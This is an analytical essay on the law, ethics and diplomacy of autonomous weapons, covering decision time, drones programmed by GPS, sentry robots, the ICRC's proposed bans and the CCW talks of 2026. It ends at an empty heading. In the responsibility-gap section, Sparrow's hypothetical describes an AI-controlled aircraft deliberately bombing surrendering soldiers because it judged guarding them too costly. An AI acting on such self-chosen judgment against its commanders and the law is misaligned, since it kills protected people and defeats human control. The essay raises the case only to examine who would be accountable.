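In general, the time left for judgement is J = T − (d + a + c + m), where T is the total time and d, a, c and m are the times for display, attention, communication and moving the control.

Three seconds is enough time to read a label and agree with it, but not to try another IFF code or call a neighbouring battery. If the operator takes five seconds instead of two to notice the alert, no time is left for judgement. Removing the officer would double the time for judgement to six seconds, but would also remove the second person who might have seen the mistake.

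If a Patriot operator has three seconds to decide and is still unsure when they run out, a Patriot in semi-automatic mode, with the operator in the loop, holds its fire and may let a real missile through, whereas one in automatic mode, with the operator on the loop, fires and may destroy a friendly jet.

Armies accept automatic fire against missiles because people can die within seconds if the missiles aren't shot down. Guards who supervise a border robot are rarely that short of time. An intruder who appears at close range with a rocket launcher would be an exception, but a robot doesn't need to be on automatic all night to deal with such cases.

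More time doesn't guarantee a better decision, either. Rogers had 220 seconds, 22 times as long as in the example, and his adviser would have needed only a few seconds to check the altitude.

### Hours to plan a strike

An officer who spends eight hours reviewing a GPS-programmed strike has far more time to decide than an operator with three seconds. The officer can order new photographs, compare maps, ask an analyst to explain a doubtful address, and, if the strike can wait, take until the next day to decide.

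Additional reviewers help most if they use independent evidence. If four reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing that the coordinates are wrong, the chance that all four miss the error is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But if they all rely on the same wrong database entry, the fourth is no more likely to find the error than the first. This is roughly what happened before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Something similar happened within a few seconds when the two Patriot batteries confirmed each other's false missile.

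The evidence also gets older while analysts check it. If they spend a day confirming that a building is a barracks, they need a new picture just before launch to see whether anything has changed.

Software that proposes targets is a decision aid, not an autonomous weapon, but it can reduce the time planners have to review each target. Suppose an officer receives four proposed targets in an eight-hour shift, and a new program raises that to 400. The time available for each falls from two hours to 72 seconds, including opening the file and talking to colleagues. Limiting how many targets one officer may approve per shift would protect review time better than a general instruction to review each target carefully.

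## Law, responsibility and the moral objection

An officer with 72 seconds to check a target has the same legal duties as one with two hours. Most of those duties come from Additional Protocol I, which sets no minimum time for a decision and mentions neither drones nor robots. Russia, Ukraine and both Koreas are parties to it. The United States, Israel, Iran and Turkey are not, although Iran designed the Shahed and Israel's army installed the Sentry Tech. The ICRC considers the main rules also customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty.

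| Duty in Additional Protocol I | GPS-programmed drone | Sentry robot that fires without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only combatants and military objectives (Articles 48, 51 and 52) | Planners judge one known target | Commanders judge everyone who might match the profile |
| Do everything feasible to verify the target (Article 57) | Planners can check the target until launch | Commanders can check the area, but not the person |
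| Launch no attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm (Articles 51 and 57) | Planners estimate the harm at one place and time | Commanders estimate it for every place and time at which the robot might fire |
| Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful (Article 57) | Nobody can after launch, unless the drone has a link | A supervisor can, if he notices in time |
| Spare people who are surrendering or defenceless (Article 41) | The drone can't detect them | The robot spares them only if its software recognises them |

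### Judging an attack in advance

The Protocol requires planners to weigh expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage before an attack, so a drone strike isn't unlawful merely because the last human decision came five hours before the explosion. For a GPS-programmed drone, they assess one place, one warhead and one time of arrival. The ICRC says they must also count foreseeable indirect harm. If they target a power station in January, for example, they have to consider the hospital that will lose its electricity.

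A commander who switches a sentry robot to automatic has to make the same judgement about people who haven't arrived yet. Lawyers disagree about whether each shooting is then a separate attack, and about when an attack begins. The ICRC's view is that each one is separate, and that all of them begin when a person activates the weapon. The 1996 protocol on landmines is a precedent, because several of an attacker's duties apply when soldiers lay the mine, before anyone steps on it. If the ICRC is right, the commander's one decision would have to be right about everyone the robot might shoot.

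If each shooting independently has a 2% chance of killing someone the law protects, the chance that n shootings kill no such person is 0.98ⁿ. That is 98% for one shooting and about 55% for thirty.

The ICRC wants commanders to ensure that every possible strike complies with the law. The duty to verify a target is more lenient, since it requires only what is feasible, and no artillery officer could guarantee the result of every shell. But a commander still needs some evidence about whoever will set off the weapon. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record the same theft whether he wanted the weapons for himself or was helping the enemy, but he loses his protection from attack only if he is helping the enemy, and only while he does so.

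When in doubt, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian. South Korea's sentry robots applied the opposite presumption. An army can argue that the fence removes the doubt, but some doubt remains if refugees also cross.

The status of objects can change too. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a hotel becomes one only through its use, for example when troops sleep there. Planners can establish that troops are in a particular hotel and send a drone there, but the troops may leave before the drone arrives. A target profile can describe a hotel's shape but not who is staying there.

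### A drone that nobody can recall

The duty to cancel an attack may never arise for a basic Geran, because its operators would not know that refugees had stopped beside the depot. Another part of Article 57 makes this gap harder to exploit, because it requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.

The ICRC argues that an army can't blame its choice of an autonomous weapon for a missing precaution if a different weapon would have made that precaution feasible. The same duty covers the choice of any weapon, including a drone that only flies to coordinates. For example, a unit planning to strike a depot beside a road that refugees use might have one Geran with a camera and a working radio link, and another with neither. If the first drone can reach the depot and the unit can spare it, choosing the second may break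 the law even before launch.

"Feasible" means practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. A link to the drone may not reach 1,000 km, or the enemy may jam it. The planners would then have to reduce the risk in other ways, such as taking a new image of the target before launch or changing the arrival time, and cancel the attack if the expected harm was still excessive.

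The ICRC says users of GPS-guided weapons also need to know how spoofing affects those weapons before they can judge whether an attack is lawful. If drones strayed by several kilometres over a city last week, planners who send more there without changing anything can hardly claim to be directing them at a depot.

### Surrender at a fence

Article 41 protects a person whom attackers recognise, or should recognise in the circumstances, as *hors de combat* (out of the fight through surrender, injury or capture). It was written for human attackers. For a robot, it makes more sense to ask what a human guard in the same place would have recognised than what the robot's camera can recognise, because otherwise an army could weaken the duty by buying a worse camera. On that reading, an army risks breaking the rule whenever its robot shoots someone whom a guard would have spared.

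There is no single agreed sign of surrender that developers could program a weapon to recognize. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium interpret a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada interpret it as a request to negotiate.

Article 40 also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC thinks armies could violate it by using anti-personnel weapons that can't recognise surrender, especially in swarms. Critics can reply that an artillery shell and a GPS-programmed drone can't accept a surrender either. But when those weapons strike a distant barracks, the soldiers there usually have no enemy nearby to surrender to, whereas a guard at a border fence could take a surrendering man prisoner.

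The rules are even stricter outside armed conflict, where human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC warns in its August 2026 working paper that police and other security forces might acquire anti-personnel autonomous weapons. A robot that shot a smuggler for matching a heat profile would be very hard to reconcile with human rights law.

### Reviewing a new weapon

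Article 36 of the Protocol requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by this duty but set up formal weapon reviews as early as 1947, according to a 2013 UN report by Christof Heyns, then the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions.

For a GPS-programmed drone, reviewers can measure how far it lands from its aim point, how large an area the warhead endangers and what happens when someone jams the receiver. A self-firing sentry robot is much harder to review because its lawfulness depends on how often it misjudges people. Suppose testers stage n surrenders and the robot recognises all of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so the testers would need about 3,000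 surrenders without a mistake to be reasonably confident that the robot fails to recognise fewer than one in a thousand. Even then, tests with healthy actors in summer would be poor evidence of how the robot would respond to a wounded man in snow.

The ICRC holds that states must review a weapon again if a modification changes how it works or what effects it has. Software that lets a Geran search for targets would require a new review, even if the drone looked the same. Lowering a sentry robot's detection threshold probably would too, since that changes whom it shoots. A weapon that keeps learning after soldiers activate it could come to behave differently from the weapon the reviewers tested.

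Governments conduct these reviews themselves and don't have to publish the results. Heyns describes the process as "internal introspection, not external inspection". The ICRC supports reviews but doesn't think they are enough, partly because governments disagree about what existing law requires of these weapons.

### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who bombed them would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

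The programmers are hard to blame if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong people. They are also hard to blame if the weapon learns from experience, because they could not predict or control what it would learn. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they would for a shell that lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for a weapon that is merely inaccurate. If the machine really chooses its own targets, though, a court would be punishing the commander for a choice he didn't make.

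The only remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks punishment makes sense only if the offender can suffer in a way we would take seriously. A robot capable of that would be a moral person, so sending it to die instead of a soldier would no longer spare anyone.

He compares such robots to child soldiers, who make real choices that their commanders don't fully control but are too young for us to hold responsible. He thinks we owe it even to enemies that someone answers for their deaths, and that we owe their relatives an explanation. He therefore concludes that using such weapons is unfair to the people they kill or, if the army blames an officer anyway, to the officer.

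Sparrow's argument depends on a much more advanced machine than the SGR-A1. The robots he describes revise their own beliefs and act on something like desires. A sentry robot that compares heat and movement with stored values has no aims of its own, so if it shoots a farmer, responsibility can still rest with the people who set the threshold, closed off the area and switched on automatic fire. Sparrow wrote that existing autonomous weapons were still comparable to long-range weapons that may go astray.

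### Command, recklessness and the state

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command can solve the problem, because commanders already answer for people who act on their own initiative. But Heyns points out that the legal doctrine of command responsibility traditionally applies when a commander knew, or should have known, that a subordinate planned a crime and failed to prevent or punish it. A robot can't plan a crime in that sense, and its commander may not understand its software well enough to foresee what it will do.

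Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility for the robots in advance. This would give the relatives of those killed someone to hold responsible, and it might make a general more careful about which robots to accept. It is less useful in a criminal court, which should convict people for what they did and knew rather than because they volunteered.

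Courts could instead examine whether the commander's own decision to use the weapon was reckless, meaning that he knowingly took an unjustifiable risk. At its middle setting, the hypothetical detector described earlier flagged about two harmless people for every hostile one. If a commander has seen that figure and still switches on automatic fire, he knows that most of the people the robot shoots may be harmless. If nobody has measured the error rate, he is taking a serious risk by using the robot at all.

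The hardest case is one in which a robot kills a farmer even though engineers tested it thoroughly and a careful commander kept it within strict limits. Perhaps nobody deserves punishment for that death. The same can be true when a shell with a hidden defect kills someone. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons whose killings typically leave nobody to blame.

International criminal law may not always cover commanders who act recklessly. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, whereas the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient in cases about attacks on civilians. National law could fill some of this gap. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that might help.

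A state can also owe compensation without anyone proving which individual was at fault. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything done by members of its armed forces. Heyns suggests relying more on state responsibility, except where armed groups use the weapons. He also suggests that armies assign responsibility before deployment, fit the weapons with recording devices and review the footage after every killing. A killing by a robot that keeps a complete log might be easier to investigate than one by a frightened soldier who remembers it poorly. However, compensation doesn't punish anyone, and a rich state may treat it as a cost of war.

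### Is there a gap for a GPS-programmed drone?

Sparrow says that fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range weapons. The responsibility gap he describes therefore doesn't arise for a basic GPS-programmed drone, because a person chose the target location and launched the drone at it.

Officials have made a similar distinction, though they were usually talking about remotely piloted drones. In OHCHR's *UN human rights expert calls for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots* (2013), Heyns said that with drones a human still decides whether to use lethal force. Yves Daccord, then the ICRC's director-general, said in Reuters' *Red Cross sounds alarm over use of 'killer robots' in future wars* (2019) that the law can hold people accountable for remotely managed drones. A Geran without a link fits their reasoning about who decides, but nobody manages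 it after launch.

Identifying the people responsible doesn't guarantee that anyone will be tried. After the Belgrade bombing, investigators could trace the wrong coordinates to particular people, but each mistake looked like carelessness rather than a crime, and the tribunal's reviewers advised against an investigation.

Spoofing further complicates responsibility. If a defender's false signals steer a drone into a block of flats, the attacker launched the explosive and the defender changed its course. The attacker should answer for sending it through interference he knew about, and the defender may have had a duty to consider where diverted drones would fall. Both made choices, so even this case lacks the kind of responsibility gap Sparrow describes.

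### What a machine cannot understand

Heyns also asks whether it would be wrong to let machines decide whom to kill even if they obeyed the law and saved lives on average. If it would, he thinks no other consideration can justify using them. In his view, a person has to decide to use lethal force and take moral responsibility for each life lost, which machines can't do because they have no morality and cannot die.

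Heyns cites a related argument by the philosopher Peter Asaro that IHL implicitly requires a human to make the decision to use lethal force. On this view, any killing that results from an automated decision is arbitrary, even if the victim was an enemy soldier whom a human could lawfully have shot. The ICRC likewise says that only humans can understand the intrinsic value of human life. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, a guest post on the ICRC's law blog, Owuamanam (2026) adds that automated weapons will do the most harm to the people least able to build or resist them.

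If a weapon is wrong because it can't understand killing, nearly every weapon except the one in a soldier's hand is suspect. An artillery shell doesn't understand death, and neither does a rifle bullet. A GPS-programmed drone can kill a clerk working late in an army building, and its planners may never have known that she existed. It is hard to see how killing her this way is more respectful than a sentry robot killing an intruder.

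The dignity argument is therefore stronger when its defenders focus on the people who use the weapon rather than on the machine. The drone's planners had to think about who might be in the building, even if they knew nothing about the clerk, whereas the robot's commander thought only about anyone who might cross a strip of ground. Artillery crews who fire at a hill don't know their victims either, so the difference between the planners and the commander is one of degree.

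Heyns draws a better distinction when he objects to removing a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". A guard watching a distant intruder on his screen can often consider that person individually, whereas an artillery crew can't consider each soldier behind a hill. If an army chooses automatic fire anyway, it gives up a decision the guard could have made about the intruder. By this argument, a border robot that fires by itself is worse than a drone sent to a depot, and a ship's missile defence, which has five seconds to fire at an object, is hardly objectionable.

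The ban on anti-personnel mines only partly supports the moral objection. Heyns lists concern about machines' power over life and death among states' reasons for the ban, but the ICRC attributes the ban mainly to the mines' indiscriminate effects.

Heyns's principle could also lead to more wrongful deaths. If guards at a fence would wrongly kill three people in ten years and a robot would wrongly kill one, the principle would still require the guards. Some people might reasonably prefer the better chance of surviving to the assurance that a person would make the decision. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, goes further and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

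### Machines without fear or anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin believes that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Heyns reports Arkin's proposal for an "ethical governor", a part of the robot's control system that would keep its use of force within the law. Heyns also sets out the broader argument that such robots wouldn't kill from revenge or panic, wouldn't rape, and could hold their fire until someone shot at them. Supporters add that robots should be compared with real soldiers, who make many mistakes, and that armies might even have a duty to use robots if they proved better.

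Some of this is convincing, particularly the point about fear, but an army keeps most of the benefit of a robot's lack of fear even if a guard approves every shot. A lack of anger doesn't help if the order itself is criminal. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and Heyns warns that a government could use obedient robots to suppress demonstrations. Soldiers can also show mercy when the law would let them shoot.

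There is very little evidence about whether Arkin is right. None of the published accounts measures how often sentry robots misjudge people or compares them with guards. *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, an August 2026 Reuters report in the Straits Times, says fully autonomous weapons are not known to have attacked human targets. The Vincennes incident is mixed evidence. Stress misled the ship's crew, as Arkin would expect, but an automatic rule would have shot down the same airliner.

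In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) says that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation instead of better outcomes for civilians. This is a reason to distrust promises of clean wars, but it doesn't refute Arkin's argument, because those conflicts involved many weapons, commanders and policies, and few if any robots of the kind he proposes.

A useful trial would test guards and robots on the same approaches by actors playing attackers, farmers and wounded men, and count each group's errors. It still couldn't test Heyns's fear that leaders will start more wars when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. If robots cut the deaths in each war by 30% but wars became 50% more common, total deaths would rise by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05).

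### What the ICRC wants to prohibit

The ICRC proposes to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. One of its officials told Al-Monitor (2026) in August that it doesn't want to ban them all. The first ban would cover weapons whose users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain how they work and what they will do. The ICRC expects this to include some swarms and many weapons that use machine learning. The second ban would cover weapons that target people.

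In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC proposed exact wording for the second ban. Under it, governments would not develop or use LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or LAWS whose target profile represents people. The first phrase closely follows the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The ICRC cites both the danger to people who surrender and the risk that armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons.

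All other autonomous weapons could attack only targets that are military objectives by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects were present. Armies would have to limit how long and how far each weapon operates and how many attacks it makes. A person would have to be able to supervise it and switch it off. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or neutralise itself.

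The September 2026 elements contain no ban on targeting people, and the November conference didn't start negotiations on one. After the conference, Cordula Droege, a director at the ICRC, again called for red lines, above all against machines that target people, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) (in Hungarian). ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law blog on 3 December, calls for states to revisit a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

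The ban would stop sentry robots from firing automatically at people, even in an empty zone in wartime. A turret that can only alert a guard would remain lawful. The Super aEgis II is a harder case because the proposed clause covers weapons designed to fire at people as well as weapons used that way, and paragraph 25 concerns what a weapon can do. Read literally, the two together would forbid a turret with an automatic mode even if soldiers approved every shot. Its manufacturer could comply by removing that mode.

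The proposals would not restrict the basic GPS-programmed drone, since the ICRC doesn't consider a weapon autonomous just because it navigates autonomously. Planners could still send one to a hotel full of troops. If engineers gave it software to search for its own targets, the proposals would bar it from operating around civilians and from attacking anything that was a military target only because of how it was being used. Those limits would rule out a drone that searches a city for propane tanks, as the one that struck Zaporizhzhia may have done.

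### Objections to the proposals

Critics can point out that the ICRC would ban a robot with no recorded killings but not a type of drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The ICRC answers that bans work best before armies depend on a weapon, citing the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Existing law already forbids people to aim a drone at civilians, so Russia's strikes show a need to enforce the law more than a gap in it. However, a treaty on autonomous weapons is unlikely to stop most of the harm that long-range drones now do.

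The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is also not clear-cut, because a weapon that attacks tanks kills their crews, who may be trying to surrender when it strikes. If a machine violates a soldier's dignity by selecting him as a target on foot, it is hard to explain why it may select the vehicle he is in. The ICRC has a stronger case on practical grounds, because a tank is much easier to tell from a civilian car than a fighter is from a farmer.

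Requiring that users be able to explain how a weapon works might rule out the more accurate of two weapons. Engineers can fully explain a gun triggered by a heat sensor, but it will still shoot a farmer. A gun that uses image recognition might make far fewer mistakes, even though nobody can fully explain the system's output. The ICRC worries most about systems whose behaviour changes after activation, so a treaty could distinguish those from fixed systems that testers can measure.

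The most serious objection comes from countries that fear invasion. If thousands of soldiers cross a border and jam the links between the guards and their guns, a turret that must wait for approval is useless. The ICRC would still forbid automatic fire, even though nearly everyone the turret shot in that situation would be an enemy. The Straits Times notes that European states have recently left the landmine treaty because of Russian threats, so governments may abandon even an established ban when they feel endangered. Hardened cables would keep some guns under human control despite jamming, unless the attackers cut the cables or killed the guards.

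## What states want and what the Geneva talks have agreed

A government that thinks it may need automatic fire can block a ban at the Geneva talks, because the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026 most of them wanted to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but the parties agreed only to spend two more years writing an "instrument" that may not be binding.

### From expert meetings to a list of elements

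According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The 2016 review conference created the GGE, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the GGE agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that people stay responsible for decisions to use them. The next review conference, in December 2021, gave the GGE ten more days of meetings (United Nations, 2022) but did not open the treaty negotiations campaigners had hoped for.

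States were divided in the 2022 papers listed by Reaching Critical Will, and they still are. The United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Canada and Australia proposed "principles and good practices". Ten other states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, proposed a roadmap towards a new protocol, the CCW's name for a binding treaty on particular weapons.

In 2023 the parties gave the GGE a task that both sides could accept, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature". This let the group draft the contents of a treaty without any state having to concede that there would be one. The group met formally for 30 days over the next three years.

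Support for going further grew quickly towards the end. Brazil and four other states spoke for 44 governments, including France and Germany, in a working paper published by the United Nations (2025). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the paper because some of its sponsors had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted just over 40 states in favour of negotiations at the start of the GGE's March 2026 session and over 70 at the end. According to Human Rights Watch, there were 76 by September, including 70 parties to the CCW, more than half its membership.

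### A night of deletions

Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters on 4 September, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that a majority supported the GGE's draft but that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. Washington had formally asked at least six governments for their support. That day the chair suspended the meeting, proposed to "stop the clock" and called delegations back for 7:30 p.m., according to the United Nations transcript. Stopping the clock lets a meeting run past midnight while keeping its official date, which probably explains why the chair dates the adoption to Friday 4 September while Human Rights Watch places it in the early hours of the 5th.

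ynet's *ברית מפתיעה* (in Hebrew), which relays an investigation by The Washington Post, describes about 15 hours of closed talks without observers, with some ten lawyers each on the American and Russian sides. Besides the references to ethics and predictability, several provisions disappeared that bear directly on sentry robots and searching drones:

- The text now refers only to IHL, where it once referred to international law as a whole. Human rights law, which is stricter about force in peacetime, therefore drops out.
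- Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews for weapons that an army has modified, for instance with new software.
- Brazil missed a prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit.
- Norway missed a rule, apparently still in the text on the last evening, that a person must authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and target parameters.

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) repeats the Post's claim that the US and Russia also forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. No measure in the December 2025 draft went that far, and such a rule would have ended automatic fire. The Post may have meant the clause that Norway mentioned, which covered changes to the targets rather than each target.

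It isn't clear which government asked for which deletion, but The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports one American motive, a desire for flexibility in how people exercise human judgement. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity because it mostly repeats general rules of international humanitarian law instead of giving developers and soldiers the specific guidance they needed.

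### Five days in November

In October, 163 states supported a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee. The ICRC, quoted by Anews, describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. The General Assembly decides by vote, so the states that disagreed could not block the resolution, but its resolutions don't oblige states to negotiate.

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had used the same method at an earlier meeting, where it agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the parties restricted observers, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). This time the dispute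 forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying The Guardian, reports that Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president on the last day after several non-party states were excluded from the negotiations.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but he records how the negotiating text changed on screen.

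| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
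| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Yeni Şafak reports that the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said only that some delegations objected to the word. The newspaper gives the replacement as "develop", but its source is a French-language broadcaster, so "develop" and "elaborate" are probably translations of the same word.

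The GGE now has two years to write the instrument and recommend its legal force, including whether it should become a binding protocol. It is due to meet in March 2027 and again in August and September. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, says the path to a binding instrument "is still open", according to Anews. *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) quotes a diplomat from a country that wanted new law, who said the outcome was disappointing "but could have been much worse".

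The mandate told delegations only to "formulate" the text, but in September they bargained over it word by word, so the choice of verb matters less than the fight over it suggests. The loss of the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more, because a government can now argue that a collection of good practices would fulfil the mandate. Thöni expects more than that, and said the work would clarify which weapons can be prohibited and which can be regulated. But no state has to accept his reading, and any state can block the result.

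### The states that want a treaty

The figures for how many states want a treaty vary because they measure different things. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries that have at some time supported a binding instrument. The 76 counted in September wanted to start negotiating soon. In November, according to Cyprus Mail, around 100 backed binding rules on a short timetable. The 163 in the General Assembly supported negotiating an "instrument", which could be a text without legal force.

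Governments explained their reasons at a preparatory meeting the week after the September session, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. Austria warned that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Ireland and Mexico said more discussion would only repeat the last ten years. Panama suggested that if the GGE got another mandate only to talk, it should meet for at most five days a year. Norway wanted a package of prohibitions, regulations and non-binding guidelines, and argued that states could settle the open questions while negotiating.

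Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push in November for a treaty within a year, according to Antena 3. Their arguments may still be right, but most of them have little to lose militarily from limits on these weapons, and the states with the most to lose are mostly opposed.

### The states that don't, and those in between

The United States says that IHL already governs the conduct of war and prefers something closer to guidelines. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the US position hardened in the six months before September. At the preparatory meeting, the United States asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how armies apply the law. Antena 3 reports that the United States proposed a five-year timetable, which Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected, saying that states could negotiate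 a treaty in 15 months. According to the same report, diplomats thought the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept, while the Russians were deliberately obstructing the talks.

Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions and says autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war. It is right that existing law applies, but states disagree about whether that law requires a human decision. Telling them to follow it therefore doesn't settle whether a sentry robot may fire on its own.

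Turkey went further than the United States, saying in its statement before the September adoption that the GGE's work should not even "serve as a step towards" a binding instrument. India was less categorical, but it wanted the group to keep deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. Israel praised the CCW as the right forum and stressed that the September text leaves the nature of any agreement open.

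China spoke in September of the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW, and Antena 3 lists it among the states that were open to a protocol in November. A protocol would restrict China little if it covered only weapons that fit China's own narrow definition.

South Korea argued for keeping the talks in the CCW with "all major states" involved. Its border gives it an obvious interest in the matter, though it didn't mention the border at the preparatory meeting. The broadcaster Antena 3 lists it as an opponent of a binding law, and lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one. Ukraine did not sponsor the 2025 paper, and it has been testing drones that select their own targets. Under a treaty, Ukraine would have to accept limits that Russia, which is attacking it, has shown no willingness to accept.

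Antena 3 contradicts itself about the Europeans, reporting in one paragraph that the European and NATO states support a new protocol or are open to it, and in another that Britain, France and Germany oppose any binding law. The three countries' own statements differ. France sponsored the 2025 paper and said in September that the next mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations of a future instrument", while accepting that others might not agree. Germany also sponsored the paper and called for collective work on "a meaningful instrument", but did not ask for negotiations. Britain did not sponsor the paper and asked for a mandate that could "command broad support". Computer Weekly had earlier listed it, along with the United States and Israel, among the few states opposed to binding protocols.

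France was willing to negotiate without insisting on a binding result, Germany was a little more cautious, and Britain was closer to the American position. Nothing they said in September supports describing France as an opponent of negotiations, though all three may have said something different in private in November.

### Speed and jamming

Military arguments for autonomy start with speed. Velez-Green points out that people have trouble controlling several machines at once. If each robot raises a alerts per minute and an operator needs τ minutes for each alert, one operator can keep up with at most

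n = 1 / (aτ)

robots. With one alert a minute from each robot and 20 seconds per decision, n is 3, so an operator responsible for ten robots would have to ignore most of the alerts. With one alert an hour from each, n is 180. An army could avoid the problem by training more operators, although South Korea wanted robots partly because it expected to run short of conscripts. Speed therefore justifies automatic fire during a mass attack, if at all, and not on an ordinary night.

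Velez-Green's other example is a sniper who may escape in the split second a human takes to decide. But a muzzle flash is much better evidence than a warm shape, so a commander could authorise a gun that returns fire at muzzle flashes and forbid one that shoots at any warm shape.

Jamming is a stronger reason for autonomy in a drone than in a sentry robot. A turret can have a cable, while a drone flying hundreds of kilometres must use radio or fly without a link. Jamming also undermines Velez-Green's safeguard of switching off a robot that makes a mistake. If the army turned to automatic fire because the enemy had cut its links, operators could not switch off a robot remotely after it shot the wrong person, and someone would have to approach it while it was still armed.

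### Do sentry robots prevent wars?

Velez-Green argues that sentry robots make war on the Korean peninsula less likely. Leaders attack when they expect to gain, and a stronger defence lowers their chance of success. Robots strengthen the defence because they don't tire or panic, and robots that fire without waiting strengthen it most. Seoul is only 35 miles south of the border, so the defenders have to hold their line until reinforcements arrive.

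Suppose a leader would gain V by winning and lose L by being defeated. If p is the chance of winning, attacking pays only when pV > (1 − p)L, which is the same as

p > L / (V + L).

If a leader would lose twice as much in defeat as he would gain from victory, he would attack only if p, his chance of winning, were above two thirds. Robots that cut that chance from 70% to 60% would deter him, but a cut from 40% to 35% would make no difference because he wouldn't have attacked anyway. The peace has held since 1953, half a century before South Korea began funding the robots, which suggests that North Korea's leaders usually wouldn't have attacked even without them.

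The argument also has to justify automatic fire specifically. Velez-Green says robots that wait for approval already "drastically improve" monitoring and reaction, so only the extra speed favours letting them fire without it. A weapon deters only an enemy who knows or suspects what it can do. North Korea may have disbelieved Samsung's denial that the SGR-A1 had an automatic mode, but keeping such a mode secret would make it a poor deterrent.

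His argument is stronger when he limits it to defence. He wants states to declare that such robots serve only to guard borders, to keep them stationary and to restrict their range. Those conditions would exclude every drone that searches for its own targets. They would also exclude the GPS-programmed drone because, although a person chooses its target, it can strike deep inside another country.

### Accidents that spread

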